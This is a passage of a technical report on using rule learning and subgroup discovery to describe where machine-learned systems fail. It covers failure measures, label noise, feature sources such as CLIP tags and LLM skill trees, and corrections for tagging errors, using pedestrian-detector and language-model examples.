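# Rule learning for finding and checking the failure regions of machine-learned systems

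## What a failure rule says and how it is measured

A failure rule is a short description of inputs on which a machine-learned system fails unusually often, for example "at night and in rain". Testers find such rules by running the system on many cases with known answers, marking each case as a success or a failure, and searching for combinations of features with high failure rates. The search methods come from two older fields, rule learning and subgroup discovery. Engineers and auditors use the rules to plan further tests, warn users and decide what to repair.

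The *system under test* is the trained model, or the product containing it, whose failures someone wants to describe. People usually know its average accuracy, such as 92% of test cases correct. If future cases resemble the test cases, people can use that figure to estimate how many failures to expect, but not which kinds of input will produce them. The 8% that fail could be spread over every kind of input, or a good part of them could occur in a few situations that some users meet every week.

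An average can hide conditions in which a system doesn't help, as automatic emergency braking for pedestrians shows. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that vehicles with the feature had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes than vehicles without it, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to the institute's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). These are crash statistics for whole vehicles, not test results for a single model, but darkness is hard for models too. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared detection in clear weather, fog, rain and at night, and found it least stable at night.

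A failure rule is short enough to read and dispute, whereas reading through hundreds of failed cases is slow and leaves two readers with different impressions. The rule also applies to cases that nobody has collected yet, so another team can check it on fresh data. Rules can guide testing too. The IIHS had to work out what the crashes had in common before it could design a new night-time test around that weak spot. It announced the test in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). Four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half got a basic score or no credit.

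### Conditions, rules and rule sets

A *condition* is a test on one feature of a case, such as "weather is rain" or "age above 68". A *failure rule* is one condition or several joined by "and". The rule *covers* every case that satisfies it, and all the cases it covers, seen or unseen, form the *failure region*. Several rules joined by "or" form a *rule set*. Machine-learning engineers call a group of cases that share certain feature values a *slice*, whether or not the system does badly on it.

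Eberlein, Cito and Grunske (2025), in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, give a real rule set from software engineering. The data describe about 50,000 commits (saved changes to a program) in Python projects, and the models under test predict merge conflicts, which arise when programmers' changes clash. Good models are right about 95% of the time. The mistakes of the model under study cluster where either of two rules holds. The first rule has two conditions, "files changed in parallel > 0 and number of commits > 1", and the second has one, "lines added > 23".

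### Measuring a rule

The following example is invented. A pedestrian detector goes through 10,000 test cases and fails on 800 of them. Its *base rate*, the failure rate over all cases, is therefore 8%. Rule B is "night". Rule A is "night and rain". Rule C is "night and rain and camera 3". Four measures describe each rule:

- *support* is the number of cases the rule covers, divided by the number of all cases;
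- *precision* is the number of failures the rule covers, divided by the number of cases it covers;
- *recall* is the number of failures the rule covers, divided by the number of all failures;
- *lift* is precision divided by the base rate.

| Rule | Cases | Failures | Support | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: night | 2,500 | 350 | 25% | 14% | 43.75% | 1.75 |
| A: night and rain | 400 | 96 | 4% | 24% | 12% | 3.0 |
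| C: night and rain and camera 3 | 12 | 7 | 0.12% | 58.3% | 0.875% | 7.3 |

An extra condition can only remove cases, so support and recall never rise when a rule gets longer, but precision can rise or fall. Here it rises steeply, and Rule C has the highest precision and lift in the table. But if engineers fixed every failure that Rule C covers, the detector's overall failure rate would drop only from 8% to 7.93%. Fixing every failure under Rule A would lower it to 7.04%, and under Rule B to 4.5%. Rule C is also based on very little evidence. If one of its seven failures had been a success, its precision would be 50%, and a search through thousands of candidate rules will find some small groups with high failure rates by chance alone.

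The tension between size and failure rate is partly arithmetic. Lift equals recall divided by support (for Rule A, 12% over 4%), and recall cannot exceed 100%, so a rule that covers a quarter of all cases cannot have a lift above 4. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same tension affects subgroups in general, because large ones cannot deviate much and small ones can deviate greatly without it meaning anything. A score that combines size and failure rate into one number still commits the user to a particular trade-off between them.

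How much worse a region looks also depends on what it is compared with. Lift compares it with all cases, including its own. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) instead compares a medical image classifier's error rate on images that have some attribute with its rate on images of the same true class that lack it. For "night", simply comparing cases inside the region with those outside it gives failure rates of 14% and 6% (450 failures in 7,500 daytime cases), a ratio of 2.3, while the lift is only 1.75. Measuring what rain adds at night requires a different baseline, the 2,100 night cases without rain, of which 254 (12.1%) are failures. The failure rate on rainy nights is roughly double that.

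Published work uses several names for these quantities. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), which studies failure patterns of large language models, uses "coverage" for what this report calls recall. In *Robust rules for prediction and description* (Manuel Proenca, 2021), coverage is the number of cases that satisfy the rule. Stringham and colleagues also replace precision with an "error ratio", failures divided by successes. Rule A has 96 failures and 304 successes, so its error ratio is 0.32. Stringham and colleagues set the cut-off for a pattern worth teaching to users at 0.5, or one failure in three cases. Rule A would fall below this cut-off, while the flimsy Rule C would pass. They say the cut-off depends on the stakes, and that one failure in four may deserve a warning in medical diagnosis.

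Their results also show that errors on the same test can be much more concentrated for one model than for another. The test was 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the curriculum standard each one exercises. Of two models that are now long out of date, GPT-4o had one standard above the cut-off, with 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, with 37.6%. No short rule will capture many of a model's errors if they are spread thinly over many kinds of case.

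### Frequent, predictable, caused

Rule A's failure rates, 24% against 8%, directly show only that the detector fails more often at night and in rain, provided that the difference is not due to chance. Someone who hears that the detector "fails at night and in rain" may also conclude that the rule identifies which individual cases will fail, or that darkness and rain cause the failures, but the rates do not directly show either.

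Rule A is a poor predictor of individual failures. If a tester predicts failure for every case it covers and success for all others, the tester raises 304 false alarms, misses 704 real failures, and is right in 8,992 cases out of 10,000. Always predicting success would be right in 9,200. Any rule whose precision is below one half is less accurate than always predicting success, and most useful failure rules for a good system have precision that low. The merge-conflict rule set of Eberlein and colleagues has a precision of 0.344 and a recall of 0.617, well above the 0.186 and 0.443 of the tool it improves on, but the model was still right on about two in three of the commits the rule set flags.

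Manuel Proenca illustrates the difference between descriptive and predictive rules with shopping baskets. Suppose 90% of all customers buy milk, but only 60% of those who buy bread and butter do. That group fits a descriptive rule, which has to pick out cases that differ clearly from the norm. It doesn't fit a predictive rule, which has to separate the outcomes, because the best guess for any customer in the group is still that they buy milk. Subgroup discovery in this strict sense describes only the data at hand, whereas a failure region includes unseen cases by definition. To make a claim about next month's rainy nights, a tester must therefore check the rule on data that wasn't used to find it.

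A rule that predicts failures only weakly can still be useful. Eberlein and colleagues suggest using such rules as "red flags" that send a prediction to manual review. With Rule A, a reviewer would look at about four cases for each failure found, compared with twelve or thirteen when picking cases at random. Whether that makes the rule worth using depends on how much effort a review takes and how much harm a missed pedestrian could cause.

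Counting failures cannot establish their cause. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a classifier has 95% accuracy but keeps making errors on a small subgroup, even after modest retraining. The labels for that subgroup may be noisier, the subgroup may differ from the training data, an unrecorded variable may account for the errors, or the model's internal representation may blur distinctions needed for this subgroup. For Rule A, annotators may have mislabelled dark, wet images, in which case some of the counted failures are not the detector's errors. Alternatively, the training set may have held few rainy nights, or the rainy test drives may have happened to take place on unlit roads, with rain itself harmless. Each explanation is compatible with 96 failures in 400 cases, and each calls for a different repair. The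 paper proposes verifying the labels independently, measuring the missing context, and trying a richer representation on the same held-out subgroup.

Repairing a model can provide evidence about the cause of its errors that a failure rule alone cannot. Eberlein and colleagues describe an earlier tool at Facebook that traced many errors of a model called Bug2Commit to long crash reports from iOS devices. Engineers responded by adding features to the model, and mispredictions fell. This supports the explanation that missing information caused the errors, whereas the original rule only showed a correlation between report length and error.

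### Where the method comes from

Rule learning began as a way to classify things. The AQ algorithm, which Ryszard Michalski conceived in the 1960s, takes labelled examples and produces if-then rules that assign a class to new ones. According to *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012), Clark and Niblett's CN2 (1989) was the first rule learner whose designers recognised the problem of overfitting, in which rules fit random errors in the data. Fürnkranz et al. regard Cohen's RIPPER (1995) as the first to deal with it effectively.

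Subgroup discovery instead aimed to find groups in a population that are large and statistically unusual with respect to some property of interest (Klösgen's EXPLORA system, 1996; Wrobel, *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups*, 1997). In Wrobel's example, patients who were once treated in a small hospital might be significantly more likely to suffer complications than the reference population. Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues, in *Subgroup Discovery with CN2-SD* (2004), combined the two lines of work by adapting CN2 to subgroup discovery. They observed that, as Rule A illustrates, subgroup discovery can often tolerate many more false positives than classification can.

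To apply this to a trained model, one makes "the model was wrong" the property of interest. Duivesteijn and Thaele (2014), in *Understanding Where Your Classifier Does (Not) Work*, did something close to this with a classifier for a telescope on La Palma, which has to distinguish flashes of light caused by gamma rays from those caused by protons. They searched for conditions under which the classifier's confidence scores ranked the two kinds of flash exceptionally badly or exceptionally well. Cito, Dillig and Kim (2021), in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction*, applied rule learning to the errors of models in use at Facebook. More recent work targets other properties. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining*, search for regions where a model is unusually uncertain or unusually sure. *Differential Subgroup Discovery*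 (2026) includes a search for groups on which two models differ in error rate. For a simple and a more complex classifier on the Adult dataset, the search found people without a PhD whose capital gains were between 2,609 and 95,725.

### Rules that imitate a model

In many papers, "rules that explain a model" describe the model's general behaviour rather than its failures. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) traces the idea to Craven and Shavlik, who wrote an algorithm that turns a neural network into a readable description. *RuleMatrix* (2018) uses the term "model induction" for treating the model as a black box and fitting a simpler, readable model to its behaviour. Such rules are judged by how closely they match the original model's predictions. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018), for instance, the rules reproduced the classifiers' predictions with an F-score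 of 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

That score does not depend on whether the model's outputs are correct. Suppose the invented detector reports "no pedestrian" whenever it is dark and the image is blurred. A rule that says this imitates the detector perfectly, whether the road is always empty or always has someone on it. Eberlein and colleagues make the same criticism of LIME and partial dependence plots, two popular methods that explain how a model's outputs relate to its inputs without considering whether the outputs are right. The same learning program can often produce either kind of rule, depending on whether it is trained to predict the model's output or whether that output is right or wrong.

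A failure rule needs the right answer for every test case, while a rule that imitates a model needs only inputs and the model itself. Those answers weren't available for real telescope data, because nobody can check which particle caused a given flash. Duivesteijn and Thaele therefore used simulated particle showers, whose origin they knew because they had set it themselves.

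## Defining failure and choosing the features that rules may use

A search for failure rules works on a table in which each row is a test case, one column marks the failures, and the other columns hold the features that conditions may use. If the failure column contains mistakes, or the table lacks the feature that matters, the search program still returns rules that look no different from good ones.

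### What counts as a failure

For a classifier, the failure column usually holds 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Defining failure for a detector takes more decisions. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) use one row per pedestrian rather than one per image. With one row per image, a picture in which the detector finds nine adults and misses a child would count as a single success or failure, and no condition could refer to the child alone. A detector's score for a pedestrian can be the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. A score below a set limit then counts as a miss. The team looks only for missed pedestrians. Describing false alarms would require features for everything on a street that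 a detector might mistake for a person.

Misses and false alarms can follow different patterns, so it helps to search for them separately. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) does this for each class of an image classifier. For the class "purse", it searches for misses among images that truly show a purse, and for false alarms among images that the classifier labels "purse". Rules about misses are useful to engineers but cannot trigger a warning while the system is running, because nobody knows the true class then.

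A model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price or a delivery time, is almost never exactly right. A tester can count every error above some limit as a failure, but then an error just over the limit counts as much as an enormous one. Pimentel, Azevedo and Torgo (2022), in *Subgroup Mining for Performance Analysis of Regression Models*, keep the size of the error instead. Their Error Distribution Rules describe regions where the errors are distributed differently from those over the whole dataset. Suppose a delivery-time model is off by 5 minutes on average, both overall and on rural routes, but the rural errors range from 0 to 40 minutes. Comparing distributions can find the rural routes, which comparing averages would miss. A tester can also apply the method to the difference between two models' errors, to find where one model is unexpectedly better than the other. The tester still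 has to choose between signed errors, which show whether a model tends to predict too high or too low, and absolute errors, which do not.

Some measures can be computed only for groups of cases. Duivesteijn and Thaele needed such a measure to search for badly ranked telescope flashes, and the best-known one is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve shows, for every alarm threshold, what share of the positive cases the model catches and what share of the negative cases it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three images with a pedestrian are scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without are scored 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair an image with a pedestrian and one without. The pedestrian image has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6,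 or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUC is computed over a group of images, so it cannot be used to mark individual images as failures, and the search has to recompute it for every candidate group. It is undefined for a group without positive cases and unstable for a group with only a few. AUC also does not depend on the detector's threshold. If darkness halved all of the detector's scores, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the scores would not change, but with a fixed threshold the detector would miss many more people.

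The choice of measure can decide whether a group looks bad. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, reports a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in a set of skin images on which a classifier was right only 5% of the time. The classifier must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant. That is a serious failure if every lesion called malignant is biopsied, but a smaller one if the only aim is to miss no cancer. The AUC within the group could be anywhere from 0 to 1, since it depends only on whether the malignant lesions scored higher than the benign ones.

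### When the reference answer is wrong

The failure column compares the system's output with a reference answer, usually from human annotators. If annotators make more mistakes on one kind of case, it can look like a failure region even when the system handles it as well as any other. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the system errs at rate *e* and the annotators at rate *w*, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured failure rate is *e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. With *e* at 8%, the invented detector's base rate, and *w* at 19%, the measured rate is 24%. Rule A, "night and rain", could therefore show its 24% failure rate even if the detector were no worse on rainy nights than elsewhere, if annotators mislabelled about one in five rainy-night images.

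Shared mistakes, by contrast, hide failures. If the annotator and the detector both miss a person in dark clothing, their outputs match, and the table records a success.

In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 64 language models within groups of similar requests, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In a group about ethical and inclusive communication, two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4's lower rank is a false sign of weakness, because its developers would probably have counted most of those refusals as successes.

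Sometimes failures come from how the categories are defined. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran a widely used image classifier on 202,599 portraits of celebrities, where the correct answer was always "person". It was right on 94.44% of them, and the groups it did worst on all involved hats. A frequent wrong answer was "artifact", and in the classifier's training data a picture of a person with an object could have either label. The rule "wearing a hat" correctly describes where the mismatches are, but retraining on more pictures of hats would not help much as long as the two categories overlap.

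To check for such problems, a tester can have a second person relabel some of the region's cases without seeing the system's output. The sample should include successes as well as failures, because checking only the failures would miss mistakes that the original annotator and the system share.

### Which cases to search

Errors on training data are a poor guide to errors on new data. If the pedestrian detector's training set contained only twelve rainy nights, a large network could memorize them, and a search of the training errors would reveal no problem with rain at night. Some of the remaining training errors may be mislabelled cases that the network could not fit along with the rest. Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021), in *FreaAI*, therefore search only test data not used in training. Their program needs each case's features, the correct answer and the model's answer, but does not need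 access to the model.

Singla and colleagues used training data anyway because ImageNet, the image collection they studied, has about 1,300 training images per class but only 50 validation images. The classifier was wrong on 31% of the training images of purses, so it had not memorised them all. Still, its failure rates and patterns of failure could be quite different on new images of purses.

A search can't find a failure region that the data do not contain, so the mix of test cases matters. For *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera generated 10,000 training images of vehicles in which certain types, such as the utility bike, each made up only 0.05% of all vehicles. With three to six vehicles per image, the whole training set contained about 15 to 30 utility bikes. Their 2,500 test images contained all types in equal numbers and revealed the trained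 detector's weaknesses. If the test images had followed the training mix, they would have contained only about four to eight utility bikes.

A test set with only a few cases from a region can easily miss a serious problem there. If a system fails on 24% of the cases in a region and the test set contains five cases from it, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.76 to the fifth power, or about 25%. Oversampling rare situations helps, but support, recall and the base rate then reflect the mix of cases in the test set rather than the mix on the road. A rule's precision carries over better, as long as the test cases inside the region are typical of those in use.

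Gaps in the data are easier to notice if the tester lists the values of each feature beforehand and counts the cases for every combination. Ackerman and colleagues took this approach from combinatorial testing, a method for choosing software tests, and in earlier work applied it to training data. The model will probably do badly on a combination with no cases in the training data. If a combination is missing from the test data, the failure search can't show whether the model fails there.

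Testers also create gaps on purpose. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who take up few pixels, because neither people nor programs can describe them reliably and because size would otherwise have dominated the results. The choice is defensible, but readers of the resulting rules need to know that the search excluded most distant pedestrians.

### Features for tables

With tabular data, the obvious features are the model's own inputs. They are already in the table, and a rule built from them applies to any future case the model can process. But facts outside the model's input can matter just as much. A model that reads chest X-rays receives only the image, yet its errors may depend on the hospital, the scanner or the hour of the day. In the invented example, the detector receives pixels but not the camera's number. If camera 3 has a scratched lens, however, "camera 3" is the shortest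 way to describe the failures.

However, recorded facts are often the wrong ones for identifying where a model fails. Bissoto and colleagues divided 22,281 test X-rays for a model that detects enlarged hearts, first by 20 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other illnesses, and then into 15 clusters that a program formed from the images' general appearance and the model's predictions. The model's accuracy was below 60% on some clusters and around 90% on most. None of the recorded attributes identified a group with accuracy that low, and the clusters did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity.

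The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because an extreme value is more likely among fifteen groups than among the two groups of an attribute like sex, and because the clustering method was given the model's predictions. Still, a team that finds little difference in results by sex and age has not shown that the model works equally well throughout the data. Clusters, however, come without a description, so someone has to look at the images and guess what they share. People often guess wrong, as a later section describes.

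Numerical features need cut points before they can appear in a condition. A domain expert can set them in advance, for instance by dividing age into young, middle-aged and elderly. A program can also choose them by looking at where the model fails. FreaAI does this with *highest-density intervals*. For a given share of the data, say 90%, this is the shortest interval that contains that share of the values. The procedure for one feature goes as follows:

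1. Find the shortest interval that contains most of the values, and compute the model's accuracy inside it.
2. Shrink the interval, typically by 5% of the data, and compute the accuracy again.
3. If accuracy has fallen, the smaller interval is a candidate for a weak region. If it has risen, the trouble lies in what the shrinking cut off, so check the strips on either side.
4. Later, set the densest range aside and repeat the procedure on the remaining data, until only about 10% of the cases are left.

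Ackerman and colleagues illustrate one step of FreaAI with a model that identifies families of frogs and toads from their calls. For one acoustic feature, the model's accuracy is 98.40% on the 90% interval (−0.07738 to 0.27257) and 98.58% on the 85% interval (−0.04553 to 0.26878). Because accuracy rises when the interval narrows, FreaAI examines the two strips it removed. Together they hold about 108 of the 2,159 test cases, and the two accuracies imply about five errors among them. That is an error rate of nearly 5%, compared with 2% overall, but it rests on very little evidence. FreaAI reports such a range only if it also passes a significance test.

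The intervals handle one numerical feature at a time. To cover combinations, the same program trains a decision tree on every set of one, two or three features to predict whether the model was right. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data by a condition on one feature, so its splits supply the cut points. On census data, where the model was about 85% accurate overall, the reported groups included people aged 33 to 64 (about 80%) and people in one class of employment who work 40 to 43 hours a week (about 67%). The team also used clustering to find groups where the model did poorly, but could not automatically identify the features responsible.

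Cut points that a program fits to failures are less exact than they look. A limit of 43 hours may mean only that the one person in the data who works 44 hours happened to get a correct prediction. Rounding the limit to 45 makes the rule easier to remember, and if the rule is sound, its failure rate should barely change.

### Features from a robust network

Images and texts don't come with ready-made columns of features, and conditions on raw pixels would be useless to a reader, so someone has to create readable features first. Singla and colleagues take them from a neural network other than the one under test. Near its output, an image network computes a list of numbers for each image, and each number responds to some visual pattern. People find these patterns hard to recognise in ordinary networks but easier in *robust* networks, which engineers train to give the right answer even after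 the small pixel changes most likely to cause an error.

For each class, the method picks the 20 numeric features that carry the most information about whether the tested classifier fails, and trains a small decision tree on them. A person works out what each feature represents by looking at the images where its value is highest, heatmaps of the image areas responsible for that value, and versions of the images that a program has altered to increase it.

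The rule for purses is "feature 1456 below 0.3641". Judging by the pictures, feature 1456 seems to respond to buckles. The classifier missed 31% of all purses and 42% of the purses that satisfy the rule. Purses that satisfy the rule account for 64% of the misses. For images that it labeled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed, the error rate rose from 21% to 32% when a feature that seems to respond to dog collars was weak.

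People were tested on whether they could make sense of such features. In a study with 312 paid online workers and 1,200 features, more than 800 features had average ratings above the middle of the scale for ease of description and for confidence. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft then examined two groups of images each. All could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe both. One difficulty was that some features mixed two things, such as sky and wires.

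This method is attractive because nobody has to think of buckles beforehand. But "no buckle" is a person's interpretation of "feature 1456 below 0.3641", and neither study checked such interpretations against a count of actual buckles.

### Tags from vision and language models

Another approach is to choose the features first and have a model determine their values for each text. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a program for this called SemSlicer. The tester enters a word or phrase, such as "Muslim". The program turns it into a yes-or-no question, can add a few examples answered by a strong language model, and has a cheaper language model answer the question for every text. A keyword search is much weaker. In a set of hotel reviews, only 6% of the texts about location contained the word "location", and a carefully extended list of expressions still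 found only 65% of them.

They tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known, in four collections of texts. They scored its tags by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for perfect tags. The best setting, in which a person edited the question, averaged 75.9%, and the best fully automatic one averaged 71.6%. The automatic setting scored 94% for hotel reviews about price but only 30% for online comments that refer to men. Some of this gap came from the human annotators' errors. Of 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently tagged wrongly, the team judged that 24 did belong to the group and that the annotators had missed them.

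A classifier did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups. The automatic tags, though imperfect, identified all seven, with one false alarm. Tagging 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per feature, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators. These figures are for language models from 2024 or earlier, so current models should do better and cost less.

A better model does not help if the tester asks for the wrong thing. A researcher who tried the program asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained "he" or "she". The researcher actually wanted texts about an imbalance of power between men and women, but realized this only after seeing the results.

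For vision models, Gannamaneni and colleagues take the features from the system's *operational design domain*, the written description of the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For pedestrians, these features include age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. They tag the images with these features using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. In driving scenes from the BDD100k collection, the detector missed an estimated 22% of the pedestrians in one of the worst groups, compared with 6% overall. That group made up 14% of all the pedestrians. Bodies hidden from view, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak groups.

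Features chosen this way are useful to safety engineers, who must argue that the system works across its stated conditions. However, a search limited to these features misses any weakness outside the list. *GH-ESD (2025)* relaxes this restriction for detectors. It generates hypotheses about weak groups, then uses a vision-language model to tie each one to a specific part of the image, so it can cover an object's surroundings as well as the object itself.

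### Scene descriptions for a rule learner

Flat tags cannot express that two properties belong to the same object. Suppose a detector has trouble with utility bikes that face south. A table with the columns "contains a utility bike" and "contains something facing south" marks both as true for a picture of a north-facing utility bike next to a south-facing car.

Collevati and colleagues solve this by describing each image as a list of objects, each with its type, colour, size, material and direction. They pass the lists to programs for *inductive logic programming*, which learn rules with variables from positive and negative examples. The positive examples are the images that the detector got wrong. One learned rule classifies a scene as hard if it contains a utility bike facing south.

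The experiment used Super-CLEVR, a generator of artificial vehicle images. Making some vehicle types rare in training produced nine weak classes across three ways of classifying the vehicles. With all the test examples, the learner FOLD-R++ found the rare type behind all nine, and Popper found six. FastLAS found five under at least one of its settings and reached the one-hour time limit on three more. With a quarter of the examples, FastLAS found seven and Popper found three.

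These results concern rule learning, not visual perception, because the scene descriptions came from the generator's records and contained no mistakes. For photographs, another model would have to produce the descriptions, and its errors would enter the rules. Simulators also keep exact records, so their parameters are convenient features.

### Skill trees for language models

Users ask language models about almost anything, so a fixed list of features is hard to write. Several methods use a language model to write the list and arrange it as a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones. To build such a tree, Zeng and colleagues first have a language model write a short description of the skill that each test question requires. A second program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar numbers. A clustering program then repeatedly divides the questions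 into smaller groups. Finally, the language model names every group by summarising the groups below it.

To find weaknesses, the method starts with the broadest groups and looks for those whose accuracy is clearly below a user-set limit. It reports a group only if all of its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the limit. Otherwise it moves on to the subgroups, so that it doesn't report all of algebra when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry.

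The team compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. One shows a language model some failed and some solved questions and asks how they differ, and the other sorts questions into a flat list of skills. Models did worse on new questions testing the weaknesses EvalTree had named than on new questions testing those the other two methods had named, as expected if the weaknesses are real. EvalTree also matched the known weaknesses more closely in most comparisons on simulated results with ten such weaknesses.

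EvalTree groups questions by topic and uses the tested model's errors only after the tree is finished. If a model fails on long questions of every topic, no branch will isate those questions. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the errors to choose the branches. At each branching point, a language model reads the questions and reference answers, but not the tested models' outputs, and proposes several ways to split the questions. The program keeps the split that most reduces the variance of the scores within the groups, with a penalty for very uneven splits. For right-or-wrong answers with accuracy *a*, the variance is *a*(1 − *a*), so a good split separates questions that the model mostly solves from those it mostly fails. When the user compares several models, the program also favours splits that increase the differences between the models' average scores.

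The test covered five models and four benchmarks, with 1,500 questions to build each tree and another 1,500 to check it. Chen and colleagues ranked the weak groups by severity on both halves and computed the rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 for TIDE and from −0.87 to 1.00 for EvalTree. Groups whose order is stable can still be only slightly weak. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points below its average in TIDE's weak groups, compared with 12 points below in EvalTree's.

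Some of TIDE's most striking contrasts may also depend on very few questions. GPT-5.4 and its predecessor GPT-5.2 differed by 0.7 points on a reading test, but the newer model was 41.2 points worse at computing with large numbers. A difference of 7 questions out of 17, or 14 out of 34, would produce a 41.2-point gap.

Other recent methods analyze units smaller than a whole task, or use fewer tasks. *CRAFT (2026)* starts from tasks that graders mark against a list of criteria, and builds its tree from the criteria instead of the tasks. An answer about tax law can meet the criterion on clarity and fail the one on cross-border rules, just as a detector can find one pedestrian in a street image and miss another. *FailureScope (2026)* reports that about 50 tasks, chosen to cover an existing list of categories, are enough for a rough profile of a new model's weaknesses.

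| Features | Where the descriptions come from | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network (Singla and colleagues) | People interpret the network's features | Whether practitioners could describe the features | 10 of 14 managed it for both groups |
| Tags (Yang, Hong and colleagues) | The tester chooses them | Agreement with known groups; weak groups found | F1 up to 75.9%; 7 of 7, one false alarm |
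| Scene descriptions (Collevati and colleagues) | The image generator's records | Recovery of deliberately created weaknesses | 5 to 9 of 9 on the full data |
| Skill tree by topic (Zeng and colleagues) | A language model | Accuracy on new questions in the weak groups | Lower than with two earlier methods |
| Skill tree by errors (Chen and colleagues) | A language model proposes, the scores decide | Same order of weak groups on new questions | Rank correlation 0.70 to 1.00 |

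The results in the last column are not comparable because each team tested something different. Tags are the natural choice for a tester who has a list of conditions the system must handle, and their accuracy is the easiest to check. The robust network and the skill trees are better for finding weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

### How tagging errors dilute a failure region

Suppose that in the invented example the clock records "night" and a vision model supplies "rain". As before, the detector fails on 24% of the 400 truly rainy night cases and on 12.1% of the 2,100 dry ones. The vision model tags 300 of the rainy cases correctly, misses the other 100, and wrongly tags 300 dry ones. If its mistakes are independent of the detector's, the 300 rainy cases it tags contain 72 failures and the 300 dry ones about 36. The tester therefore sees 108 failures in 600 tagged cases, a failure rate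 of 18% instead of 24%. Among the 1,900 untagged cases the rate is 12.7%. Rain at night doubles the failure rate, but the tester would measure an increase of only about 40%.

The tester can undo this by checking a sample of tags by hand. Half of the tagged cases are truly rainy, and so are 5.3% of the untagged ones (100 of 1,900). Let *r* be the true failure rate on rainy nights and *d* the rate on dry ones. Then

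0.5*r* + 0.5*d* = 0.18

0.053*r* + 0.947*d* = 0.127

and the solution is *r* ≈ 24% and *d* ≈ 12%. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive the general form of this correction and build it into their search. They check 60 images per attribute, which leaves noticeable uncertainty. If the tester in the example estimated the share of truly rainy cases among the tagged ones as 40% or 60% instead of 50%, the corrected rate would come out as 27% or 22%. And if rain were equally common among tagged and untagged cases, the tag would carry no information, and the equations would have no unique solution.

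The team's own CLIP tags were often wrong, which shows why they need checking. In railway scenes, only 42% of the pedestrians whom CLIP tagged as young were young, and in one set of city scenes it recognised only 23% of those in bright clothing. The celebrity portraits have human annotations, so the estimated error rates can be compared with the true ones. For women wearing hats, the classifier's true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's tags was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with a hat and no beard, the true rate was 51%, but the correction raised the estimate from 33% to 69%. The team considers an overestimate the safer mistake. That is reasonable when the result only decides where to look next, but a corrected rate should not be reported as a measurement.

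Tagging errors can also make a group look weaker than it is. SemSlicer's one false alarm concerned texts about gay people. The hate-speech classifier was 70.6% accurate on the true group and 63.8% accurate on the texts SemSlicer tagged. SemSlicer may have wrongly included some of the collection's texts about transgender people, on which the classifier was only 53.3% accurate.

The simple correction assumes that the tagger and the system under test make unrelated mistakes, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. In the worst case, related mistakes can hide a failure region completely. Suppose the 100 rainy cases that the tagger missed are those with water on the lens, which also confuses the detector, and that they contain 48 of the 96 failures instead of 24. The 600 tagged cases then contain 48 + 36 = 84 failures, or 14%. The 1,900 untagged cases contain 266 failures,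 also 14%. Because the two rates are equal, the correction cannot recover the region. A random sample of 60 tagged images would not reveal the problem. Checking the tags separately for the detector's failures and successes would, since on rainy nights the tagger missed the rain in half of the failures but in only 17% of the successes.

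## Scoring a candidate rule

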